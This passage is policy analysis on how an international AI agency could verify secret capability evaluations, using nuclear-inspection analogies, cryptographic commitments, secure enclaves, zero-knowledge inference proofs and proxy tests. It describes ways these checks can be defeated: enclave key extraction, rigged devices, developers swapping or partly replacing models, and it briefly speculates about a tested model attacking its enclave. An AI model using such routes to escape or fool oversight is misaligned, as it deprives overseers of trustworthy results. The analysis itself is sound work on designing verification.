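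Recipients of secret evidence were stricter when they were about to punish someone. The IAEA called information credible even though Iran had no copies of it, because the agency was assessing a programme and could express different degrees of confidence about each part. Judges who were asked to keep a man locked up or his assets frozen wanted him to know the allegation, and they would not decide the case on undisclosed evidence alone. It would make sense for an AI agency to apply the inspectors' standard when passing on a warning, and a stricter one, closer to the courts', before cutting off a country's supply of chips.

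Courts could also penalize secrecy. The US government can lose a prosecution if it withholds too much, and the EU lost the Kadi case. The IAEA had no such power over the states that supplied the alleged studies. It could ask them for copies to give to Iran, but they could refuse and still expect the agency to use what they had sent. An AI agency would be in the same position unless its founding rules said how much weight to give evidence that the supplier refused to let anyone check.

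### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

The Niger papers did not change between February and March, but a developer can replace an online AI model overnight without changing its name. An agency that arrives three months after a secret test may therefore be examining a different system. A state can also alter a building, as Parchin shows, but old satellite photographs still recorded what had stood there. A private model has no comparable record unless somebody has kept a copy. Models that anyone can download are better evidence than any building in this respect, because thousands of people hold identical copies.

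Showing test questions to the accused developer may also spoil them for testing later models, whereas a forged letter can still be examined after the government of Niger has seen it. A second test with a different result doesn't necessarily refute the first, because the elicitation may have differed.

Most of the corroboration in these cases came from traces of past events, such as burnt ground or a forger's mistake about how official letters were written. A dangerous capability leaves no traces until somebody uses it, so an agency told that a model could help build a bomb has no such evidence to check. Cyber test results are easier to corroborate, because another expert can examine a flaw that a model found in real software. For nuclear and biological uplift, the nearest equivalent is another test, which again raises the question of who can mark the answers.

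Inspectors and courts can also be slow. The IAEA took ten years to reach its final assessment on Iran, and the MH17 court gave judgment more than eight years after the crash. The halt in the Lubanga case lasted five months. Downloadable models can match a closed model's cyber abilities in about five months, so a similar dispute over the records of an AI test could last until the finding is no longer useful.

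Criminal courts also let the accused go free when the evidence is too secret to test. An AI agency has no equally safe default. If it disregards a secret finding because nobody can check it, and the finding is right, a dangerous model stays in use. If it acts on every such finding, governments can use secret findings to damage foreign companies.

AI testers can sometimes repeat a test, whereas the inspectors and judges could not have the events they were investigating, such as Iran's activities in 2003 or the firing of the missile at MH17, repeated under observation. A developer that still has the model can repeat a test once it knows the task, as Anthropic did when it gave the tasks behind the Fable 5 directive to its other models. A government could also repeat its own secret test in front of an outsider, if they could agree on what the outsider would be allowed to see.

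## Technical ways to confirm a secret test without revealing it

Since the 1990s, nuclear experts have worked on ways to let an outsider check a secret object without seeing it. A country that promises to dismantle warheads must convince inspectors that the objects it hands over are real warheads, but a measurement detailed enough to prove this also reveals the design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device or procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

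### Checking a warhead behind a barrier

In 1996 the IAEA, Russia and the United States started the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons, including parts that still had their secret shapes. Their engineers reduced the problem to a few yes-or-no questions: whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed amount. Detectors would pick up neutrons and gamma rays, a computer behind an information barrier would compare the readings with the agreed limits, and the inspector would see only a green or red light. By the time the initiative ended in 2002, the parties had prototypes and a draft legal agreement, but neither country had submitted weapons material under it, and neither did so later.

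The host must be sure that such a device has no hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector must be sure that the green light comes from a measurement rather than a switch the host controls. The host might alter the device if it is left in their care beforehand, and the inspector might recover the secret from it if allowed to take it home afterwards.

Britain and Norway began working on this together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it make them, so the Norwegians could realistically stand in for the staff of an international agency. The two countries jointly designed a simple information barrier. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, and Norway played the weapons state, using a cobalt source in place of plutonium.

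Random choice is one way to catch a rigged device. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical barriers, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged one, the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of using it and will otherwise find it. If the host rigged two or more, the inspector is certain to find at least one. The host can let the nine go because they have never been near a warhead.

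In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a test in which the detectors never record the secret. Their method sends neutrons through the object being inspected towards an array of detectors that the host has secretly preloaded with counts. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector, for example, the host preloads that detector with 700 to bring its total to 1,000. Every other detector also finishes at about 1,000, so the inspector sees a uniform image that contains no information about the design. A fake that let 400 neutrons through would bring that detector's total to 1,100.

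The host could try to load the detectors so that a fake would pass. To prevent this, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which to use on a reference warhead and which on the object under test. A host who adjusts one set has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and less than one chance in a thousand of going undetected through ten rounds. A team that included Glaser and Goldston later tried the method on arrangements of metal cubes. The method depends on having a reference warhead everyone accepts as genuine, perhaps one inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile.

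Unlike a warhead, the software used in an AI test can be copied exactly, so two parties can read the same program before it runs and later confirm that no character has changed.

### Sealing the test in advance

A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. An institute can use this to make a cryptographic commitment. Before it receives the model, it puts the test items, reference answers, scoring rule and pass mark into a file and gives the agency the fingerprint. Later it can show the file to someone entitled to read it, such as a judge, who recomputes the fingerprint and checks whether it matches.

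The file must also contain a long random number. If the institute fingerprinted only a pass mark between 0 and 200, anyone could fingerprint all 201 possible marks and see which one matched.

A commitment proves that the institute did not change the test after seeing the results. This makes the verdict stronger evidence, but the questions may still be bad or the reported score false. An institute could also seal ten tests and reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted, so the agency should number the commitments and require a result for every one.

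Inspectors can check quality by sampling if the institute seals each item separately. Suppose a tenth of the items are worthless, perhaps because the reference answer is wrong, and an inspector opens 20 at random. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the inspector finds at least one worthless item about 88 per cent of the time. Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults:

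| Share of items that are worthless | Chance of finding one in 20 opened | Chance of finding one in 50 opened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% |

These figures assume a large test. For a 200-item test, the chance in the first row rises to 89 per cent because the inspector never draws the same item twice.

The inspector has to choose the items after the institute has sealed them, and has to know enough to recognise a worthless one. The inspector also reads every opened item, and so needs a clearance if the test is classified. If the institute declined to open 5 of the 20 chosen items on security grounds, a cautious inspector would have to treat those five as possibly worthless.

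### Running the test in a secure enclave

Even after these steps, the agency still has to trust the institute to run the sealed test and report the score honestly. The institute and the developer may not trust each other either. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so companies strictly control access to the weights. The institute, for its part, wants to keep its questions from the developer.

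A secure enclave is protected computer hardware that runs agreed code on data neither party can read, and can prove which code it ran. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into it, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. As the enclave starts, it fingerprints each layer of its software and signs the list. This signed list is called an attestation.
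3. The developer and the institute each compare the fingerprints with those of the code they have agreed to.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the institute sends in the encrypted test items. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The code runs the test and releases the agreed result. The enclave then shuts down and destroys its keys.

An international agency could join as a third party with no secrets of its own. If the attestation included the fingerprints of the test and the model, the agency could confirm that a particular set of weights scored 137 out of 200 on the test the institute had sealed in March.

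The developer's code for running the model may be a trade secret, in which case the institute can't read all of it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) propose letting the developer black out some lines. The software checks that the hidden lines use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. No operation on the list can send data out of the enclave.

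### What the trials have shown

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial in 2024 in which the UK's AISI and Anthropic took part. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data that organisations don't want to share, ran GPT-2 against five rows of a biology dataset. The model and the dataset were both public stand-ins for secret material. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on and approving the computation.

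In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge (2025) then built a system that also publishes signed results in a public log. They ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs large models, so it produced only 1.84 tokens a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens a second, at $0.12 per 100,000. The compressed model also scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the fuller version on the GPU.

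Enclaves that include GPUs have removed most of this penalty. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on the enclave service of their company, Tinfoil. The trial ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, across eight GPUs. The protection slowed ordinary use of the model by about 7 per cent. The slowdown rose to 33 per cent when the testers attached tools that record the model's internal activity, mainly because the tools made the processors exchange many more encrypted messages. An institute could accept either slowdown. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no company had to risk anything valuable in the trial.

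Google DeepMind took that risk, on a small scale, in a pilot it announced in August 2026. It put the private weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave in Google's cloud. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, contributed prompts that no model had processed, some about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and cyber attacks. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of the same model with its own private prompts on harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

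The technical report acknowledges that the pilot fell short of the full design. Gemini depends on proprietary code that the engineers could not replace in time, so the testers couldn't inspect all of it or confine it to the agreed list of operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, as if the host of a nuclear inspection had supplied the barrier and certified that it was genuine. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested.

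The pilot produced no published scores and used Flash Lite, a small model that fits on one GPU. But it went further than the 2024 trial because a company and a tester both put real secrets into the same machine. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the approach will matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or those run by government bodies.

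The US government's CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), lists national security among the possible reasons for keeping data, models or benchmarks confidential. It says the work will inform voluntary standards and gives AI's effect on workers' productivity as an example of what to measure. It doesn't mention classified tests or an international recipient. NIST has since listed many other CAISI publications, but no results identifiably from this agreement.

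### How much the answer gives away

Even a perfect barrier releases its answer, and that answer contains some information. A result with n possible values reveals at most log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a test of 200 items that are each right or wrong:

| What leaves the enclave | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
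| Total score | 201 | 7.65 bits |
| Result for each item | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

This arithmetic is reassuring for a developer. At eight bits per parameter, GLM-5.1 would be about 6 trillion bits, and smuggling it out through item-by-item results would take some 30 billion runs. Full replies carry much more information than item-by-item results, so a developer would want to limit their length and number.

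The number of bits in a disclosure is a poor guide to whether a government can safely release it. Whether a model can solve the step that stops most weapons programmes is a single bit, but it may be the most sensitive fact in the file. Small disclosures also add up. A tester who could change the scoring rule between runs might learn the result for a different item each time, and after 200 pass-or-fail verdicts would have every result from a 200-item test. The parties therefore have to agree on the number of runs as well as the form of the answer.

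The calculation also covers only the official output. The organisers of the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster of enclaves could reveal proprietary details of the model.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the statement would be that weights with a certain fingerprint produced a certain reply to a certain prompt. A computer converts each step of the model's calculation into equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. A verifier can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the machine that made it.

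Until recently this was too expensive for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one use of a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on a much larger model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system and compares it with FlashProve:

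| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds for one use | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Size of proof | 183 kilobytes | 135 megabytes | 19 megabytes |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |

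Proving is still much slower than running the model. Proving a text with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it with Sable's own software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. This is affordable for a short written test. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so proving 200 items of that length would cost about $13 and take one GPU five hours. A long cyber test is not feasible, because Sable has proved sequences of only up to 16,384 tokens, while AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in a single attempt on The Last Ones.

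These systems also prove the output of a slightly altered copy of the model, while an agency wants to know about the original. Developers run their models with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can change with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles at once. Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so the copy uses whole numbers. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token 86.3 per cent of the time. Its copies of two newer models score within two points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A gap of that size is harmless unless the model is near the threshold, where the copy could pass a test that the original fails.

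*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the copy by checking random parts of the original computation, within a margin for rounding. This follows the same logic as opening sealed test items at random. With the default settings, 315 samples will almost certainly catch a company that has replaced half of the computation or half of the reply. Catching one that has replaced a tenth takes 2,073 samples. The method suits Song's purpose of catching companies that secretly give customers a cheaper model, but is much less suitable for a weapons test, because the dangerous part of a reply may be one sentence and a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass.

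The larger difficulty is that whoever makes the proof must hold both the model and the prompt in readable form. FlashProve is designed for a customer who wrote the prompt and wants to know which model answered it, whereas an agency needs a proof that hides the prompt. Song's design hides some prompts, so this is probably achievable. An institute testing a model that anyone can download would have both the model and the prompts, so it could in principle prove to the agency that a sealed test gave a certain score without revealing any questions. Nobody appears to have done this with a weapons test. For a private model, the developer would have to give the institute the weights, or the two would have to make the proof inside an enclave. A broken enclave could leak the weights or the test questions, but it couldn't produce a valid proof of a false score.

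### Trust in the hardware

Enclaves protect data well against a curious cloud provider, but the opponents in an international dispute would be governments with physical access to the machine. NVIDIA puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" outside the scope of its H100 chip's protection, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. Google's pilot relied on the same Intel technology, though an attacker would first have had to get into Google's data centre.

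Commercial use of enclaves also shows signs of trouble. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. The service OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. This doesn't show that an enclave failed, since a prompt can leak before reaching one.

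For a global agency, the nationality of the hardware's maker may matter as much as the hardware's quality. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. A Chinese official would have to believe that none of them had given the US government a signing key, and an American official would have similar doubts about a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' enclaves so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false score harder to pass off but leaks more likely, because breaking any one enclave exposes the test and the weights.

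Attestations also depend on digital signatures. Intel's and AMD's chips use elliptic-curve signatures, which are older than the post-quantum standards that the companies said were unaffected by the flaws of December 2026. The identities of the affected algorithms are still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the flaws affect elliptic-curve signatures.

Finally, the model under test may be a threat to the enclave. Models that can do original security research are the most likely to find a flaw in it. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could make it safer to test advanced models for hacking ability, because a model that altered its surroundings would change the fingerprint and stop the machine. This would require continuous checks, since the enclave fingerprints its software as it loads and would otherwise miss later changes.

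### Graders and the deployed model

An enclave can score a multiple-choice test by itself, but if the answers are paragraphs about weapons design, a cleared specialist has to read them. In Google's pilot, the replies left the enclave for AVERI's staff to grade, so an outsider would have had to trust AVERI for any score. A proof of which model wrote the answers does not show whether they were graded correctly.

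An institute could reduce bias by mixing answers from several models and having graders seal their marks before they learn which model wrote each answer. This would make it hard for graders to favour their own country's developer, though they could still all make the same mistake.

The agency also needs to know that the tested model is the one in use. Warhead inspectors face a similar problem when they need to find a genuine reference warhead. Schnabl and colleagues would run the public service in an enclave too. The enclave would load only weights whose fingerprint matched the one in the audit log, and each user would get a signed statement linking the reply to the audit result. This would catch a developer who submitted a weak model for testing and sold a strong one.

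A check that compares fingerprints would also reject many honest developers. Institutes often test a version that the developer has trained further to remove its refusals, so its weights and fingerprint differ from those of the version on sale. Schnabl and colleagues solve a similar problem for compressed models by making the compressed copy inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the copy came from the original. A developer could remove the refusals inside an enclave in the same way. Each update would still need a new audit, unless a rule set how much could change without one.

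### Classified items on a shared machine

A government may refuse to put classified test items into an enclave even if the hardware is secure. US agencies may process classified information only on systems that an official has authorised for that level, and encrypted memory alone doesn't make a commercial server eligible. Cloud companies run separate data centres for classified work, but foreign inspectors can't enter them. Officials would be especially reluctant with Restricted Data, which the United States has no legal way to share with an international agency. The government would also have to rule that a secret file's fingerprint and the score that leaves the enclave are not classified.

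Bringing the model to the test would be more realistic. American developers already let CAISI test their models in classified environments, so using an enclave there would add little risk for them. The agency could then receive a signed score. But a Chinese developer would be very unlikely to send private weights to a machine inside an American weapons laboratory.

The agency would then have to trust a machine in the host's own building, as the nuclear inspectors did, and could use their solution. The agency and the host could jointly buy ten identical servers, load them with the agreed software and lock them up. On the day of the test, the agency would pick one to stay in the laboratory permanently. It could take the other nine away and dismantle them, since they would never have held any classified questions.

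## Cleared staff, substitute tests and the decisions an agency could base on them

A sealed server can prove which questions a model answered, but someone has to read the file to judge whether the questions were sensible and whether the specialists marked the answers correctly. The file's owner would let few, if any, of an international agency's staff see it. The agency could borrow cleared specialists from governments. It could also do without the file, either by running an open test whose results predict those of the secret one or by getting the institute to write part of its report for outsiders from the start.

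### Two inspectors and Libya's bomb drawings

In December 2003 Libya gave up a secret nuclear programme and revealed that it had drawings for a nuclear weapon from Pakistan. The IAEA does not give its employees security clearances, so it turned to two inspectors, one French and one American, who were weapons engineers with clearances from their own governments. The American, Robert Kelley, describes the work in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023).

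The two men had one day with the drawings before the United States and Britain took charge of them. Secrecy rules forbade the men to confirm or deny that the drawings were accurate. They reported that the arrangement of the metal and explosive parts was consistent with an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material. They also reported that the IAEA could not determine whether the device would work.

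This told other governments little about the drawings. But the inspectors also used what they had read to list the machine tools, explosives and other equipment that Libya would need to build the device, and then looked for them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) lists 18 sites that inspectors visited in January and 11 in April, including missile factories, universities and a bomb-filling plant. Some sites had equipment that could have supported a weapons programme, but none had a dedicated capability to make weapon parts. Other member states could assess that result without seeing the drawings.

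The IAEA did not want to keep the drawings because it had no secure way to store them. They went to the United States under the agency's seal and legally remained the agency's property. According to Kelley, the agency's director general had first wanted them destroyed in Libya, but realised that they were legal evidence. HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says* reports that, in a related case, investigators found plans for a more compact warhead on computers owned by Swiss businessmen, and Swiss authorities later destroyed the computers' contents. Destroying files removes the risk of a leak, but nobody can then check them to settle a dispute about what they contained.

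Libya said it had never had any other weapon documents. The IAEA wrote that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove this. Reuters reported that the IAEA eventually concluded that Libya had eliminated the programme, and said inspections there would become routine.

### A reading room for test files

An AI agency could copy this arrangement with a panel of perhaps five specialists. The institute would keep the file in its own building, and the panel would travel there, leave its phones outside, and choose which transcripts to read. The institute would want to check the panel's report, which would give it a chance to soften the conclusions. It could still refuse access, but the agency could prevent it from editing the conclusions by agreeing beforehand on a short list of permitted ones: that the file supports the institute's verdict, supports part of it, doesn't support it, or is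 too incomplete to judge.

In Libya, the drawings came from the country under inspection, so neither inspector's government had to reveal its own secrets. The United States, by contrast, would own an American test file and decide who could read it. American law would in practice bar Chinese or Russian readers from seeing answers marked as classified nuclear information.

Yet readers from rival states would add the most credibility. In the earlier example, an institute had a 30 per cent chance of saying "dangerous" whatever it found, and that verdict raised the agency's estimate from 20 to 41 per cent. Suppose a reader always accepts an honest verdict and rejects four out of five verdicts that the institute would have given regardless. If this reader confirms the verdict, the estimate rises to about 64 per cent. A friendlier reader, who rejects only one such verdict in five, raises it to 44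 per cent.

If anyone can download a model, rival states could test it without showing each other anything. Weapons specialists in each country could ask the model their own questions, grade its answers, and send the agency only an overall verdict. If American and Chinese specialists agreed that the model was dangerous, other governments would have good reason to believe them, because the two governments seldom share a motive to exaggerate.

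Kelley thinks that future disarmament may need a standby group of inspectors cleared for weapons information. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they would have to come from the five states it recognises as nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. In an AI agency staffed this way, all other members would depend on the honesty of those five, which include the governments with the most to lose from some findings. HeraldNet's *China ID’d as source of Libyan nuke papers* reports that American, British and IAEA experts analysed Libya's drawings, which investigators traced to China. A Chinese engineer might have been the quickest to recognise the design and would have had the strongest reason to keep quiet. The agency could reduce this problem a little by letting the non-nuclear members choose the panel from a longer list of cleared candidates.

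Suitable people are scarce even within one country. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that most American experts in AI security work outside the government, and existing hiring and clearance procedures can't bring them in quickly enough for a crisis. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a centre where the US government and AI companies would share classified information about threats. She expects the cleared group to stay small and consist only of US citizens, and would supplement it with "one-time read-ons", which let a person see one secret without gaining wider access. An international panel would have to find people who understand both weapons and AI testing, and whom several governments would accept.

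The agency would also need better security habits than some earlier inspectors had. Kelley recalls that UN inspectors in Iraq showed secret aerial photographs to their Iraqi counterparts to speed things up. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, UN officials brought an interpreter with them to question him. The defector told them to get the interpreter out of the room, saying the man worked for him.

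### An open test that predicts the secret one

With a proxy test, the agency doesn't have to read the file. The institute writes an unclassified test, runs it and the classified test on the same models, and measures how well the unclassified results predict the classified ones. If they predict them well, the institute gives the agency the unclassified test. The agency can then use it on models from any country, including models the institute has never seen.

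Suppose the institute has run both tests on 30 models, with these results:

| | Above the classified threshold | Below the classified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Open test flags the model | 9 | 2 |
| Open test does not flag it | 1 | 18 |

The open test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 9. An agency that initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20 per cent should raise it to about 69 per cent after a flag and lower it to about 3 per cent without one. However, these rates come from only 30 models, ten of them dangerous. The true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent, and the false-alarm rate from about 1 to 32 per cent. With the lowest detection rate and the highest false-alarm rate, a flag would raise the estimate only to about 30 per cent. Several of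 the 30 models would probably also be versions of one another, which would make the effective sample even smaller.

The institute might prefer to report a correlation between the two scores, but this can be misleading because newer and larger models tend to do better on almost any test. Two tests can therefore correlate strongly across a wide range of models and still give different results for those near the threshold. Suppose the open scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the classified scores differ from the predicted ones with a standard deviation of 8. The correlation is then about 0.93. But if the errors follow a bell curve, a model predicted to score 5 points below the classified threshold still has about a 27 per cent chance of being above it.

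Releasing the comparison could also reveal roughly how capable a model must be to cross the secret threshold. Anyone could work this out if the institute announced, for example, that a score of 62 on the open test corresponds to that threshold. The detection and false-alarm rates reveal less, but a government would still have to clear them for release because they come from classified results.

A cleared panel could also check this comparison. Its members would need a list of models and scores, and some assurance that the institute hadn't left any models out. A government might show a foreign statistician such a list even if it would never show them a marked answer about weapons design.

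### What existing proxy tests can show

The best-known open test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Its biology section has 1,273 questions and its chemistry section 408, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). Its creators removed sensitive information before publishing it, which makes the test safe to share but probably also took out some of the questions that would best predict a classified result.

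Nobody appears to have published a comparison between WMDP, or any other open test, and a classified one, so outsiders can't say how well any existing proxy works. One reason for doubt, given in *The LLM Mirage* (2026), is that a model can answer detailed questions about chemical precursors without being able to design a workable way to make or deliver a chemical weapon. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar result at Google, which tested its model on WMDP, two other outside benchmarks and its own unpublished questions. Some answers were precise and potentially usable, but the model did not consistently help with all the steps where an attacker would get stuck.

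The choice of open test also affects how large an improvement looks. Amazon's Nova Premier outscored Nova Pro on all four weapons-related benchmarks the company used, but by a wider margin on the two that focus on procedures.

A small trial with people might be a better proxy than a quiz. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), from Amazon's responsible-AI team, sets three conditions for such a trial. The participants must fit a defined class of non-experts, the attack scenarios must cover the relevant threats, and access to the model must improve the participants' plans by a statistically significant amount compared with public tools. Whether the last condition is met depends heavily on the number of participants. Even a 40-point improvement could fall short of significance with ten people in each group, while a trivial improvement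 could be significant in a trial of several thousand. An agency would therefore also want to know the size of the effect.

Even a good proxy can stop working when a new kind of model appears. The institute learned the relationship between the two tests from older models, which may have failed the classified test because they lacked knowledge. A new model might fail it because it can't plan a long project, or pass it by working out steps that the open test doesn't cover.

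A different problem is that training on the open test can inflate the open score, as with any published test, and give the agency a false alarm. The score could also be falsely reassuring, because researchers use WMDP to develop methods for removing hazardous knowledge from models. A developer could remove the knowledge WMDP covers but leave some of what the classified test measures, so the open score would fall much further than the danger.

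An open test also loses its value once every strong model gets nearly full marks. Under one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a benchmark can serve as an early indicator only if the best models typically score below 70 per cent. The developer then makes a deeper assessment before deciding how dangerous a model is. An agency could use a proxy in the same way, to choose which models deserve a closer look. It could keep half the questions private. The institute could repeat the comparison for each generation of models and withdraw its endorsement if the tests no longer agreed.

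### Reports with a part made for sharing

Intelligence agencies often divide a report with a "tear line". The text below the line has a lower classification, so a recipient can share it without the secret text above. In War on the Rocks, Hersman calls tear lines essential for her proposed centre, along with downgrading the secret part after a set time.

In an AI test, the shareable part could be the short list of rounded facts described earlier. If the institute drafted this list as a form before the test, reviewers would only have to check the entries afterwards. Starting from a finished secret report would leave the agency waiting while officials argued over every sentence.

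The institute should also record when the rest will become public. For a cyber finding, this could again be the day the flaw is repaired. A biological finding might have a review date instead, since the hazard may last for years. The institute can't promise a date for Restricted Data.

Officials could still withhold every awkward result as classified, or keep extending the deadline. Rasser proposes a safeguard for the United States, in which a new security agency would have to issue unclassified findings. The agency could impose a temporary restriction after a 72-hour emergency review, but the restriction would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. An international agency could adopt the same rule, so that a government that did not release its evidence in time would lose the measure it had requested.

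A release date is useful only if the file is kept until then. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA wrote summary reports for policymakers but lost its files on the day-to-day inspections. Kelley writes that some of these files were found in 2008 and then shredded.

In early 2003, a French-led team of inspectors in Iraq made two copies of each computer drive it examined at Iraqi trading companies. The team kept one copy and left the other with Iraqi officials under an IAEA seal, with a digital fingerprint that would expose any change. An AI institute could likewise leave a sealed, encrypted copy of its file with the agency and keep the key until the release date. This would be unwise for weapons data that must stay secret for decades, because somebody may break the encryption before then.

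### Who should see the evidence

Governments that trust an institute may accept its summaries. Relying on summaries is quick and often works when the remedy is easy. Britain's confirmation of the encryption flaws, for example, gave other countries enough reason to update their systems. In the Libyan case, member states similarly relied on two people's reading of drawings that the states never saw. But governments disagree about whom to trust, and an agency with rivals among its members can't simply adopt one side's judgment.

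Others would keep the sharing among allies. Hersman argues that a fully joint body would be too complex and slow to negotiate, and prefers a network of national bodies that might expand through the Five Eyes. A paper from the Hoover Institution similarly calls for an "allied ecosystem of AI threat assessment and defenses". Rasser, also in War on the Rocks, wants allies to start by recognising one another's security evaluations, then adopt common testing standards and, much later, align export controls. He argues that most allied institutes lack the model access, computing power and cleared staff for their own reviews, and that mutual recognition would spare allies' companies from repeating the same review in every country.

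This is the most practical proposal for sharing details, because allies already have secure channels. But Rasser's suggestion that countries recognise foreign reviews before agreeing on standards is risky, because a country may not know whether a review measured what that country cares about. A finding by an American-led group against a Chinese company would also look like trade policy to many governments.

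The opposite position is that an agency should rely only on evidence that all its members can examine. Kelley's account of Iraq gives it some support. In 1992 inspectors received reports that Iraq had buried highly enriched uranium in graveyards. The reports were weak and contradicted what the inspectors knew about Iraq's technology, so digging up the graves would have caused an uproar with little to gain. Yet the story kept reaching the press, and critics cited it as proof that the inspectors hadn't pursued every lead. Kelley says such claims helped keep sanctions in place. If the agency had relied only on open evidence, the inspectors could have closed the matter.

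The rule would have serious drawbacks for an AI agency, however. The agency could do a lot on cyber attacks, where much of the evidence can be made public, but little on nuclear weapons. Sharing hazardous biological evidence with every member would also increase the chance that it reached an attacker.

Proposals for international bodies concentrate on other kinds of evidence. Scholefield and colleagues review them under scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentives, with no separate heading for classified evidence. In many of the proposals, evaluation results decide whether a developer may continue with a model, so access to those results is important. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to their proposed treaty to meet at least once a year to review its limit on training compute. That arrangement suits a compute limit, but the parties could hardly review a secret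 capability threshold in the same way.

Belfield would build an international agency out of the existing network of institutes. It would start with evaluations and later move on to monitoring safeguards and trial inspections of data centres. One method he describes for national auditors avoids exposing secrets. The auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The more detailed plans for classified material, from Hersman, Rasser and the Federation of American Scientists, are designed for American institutions, with allies joining later, if at all.

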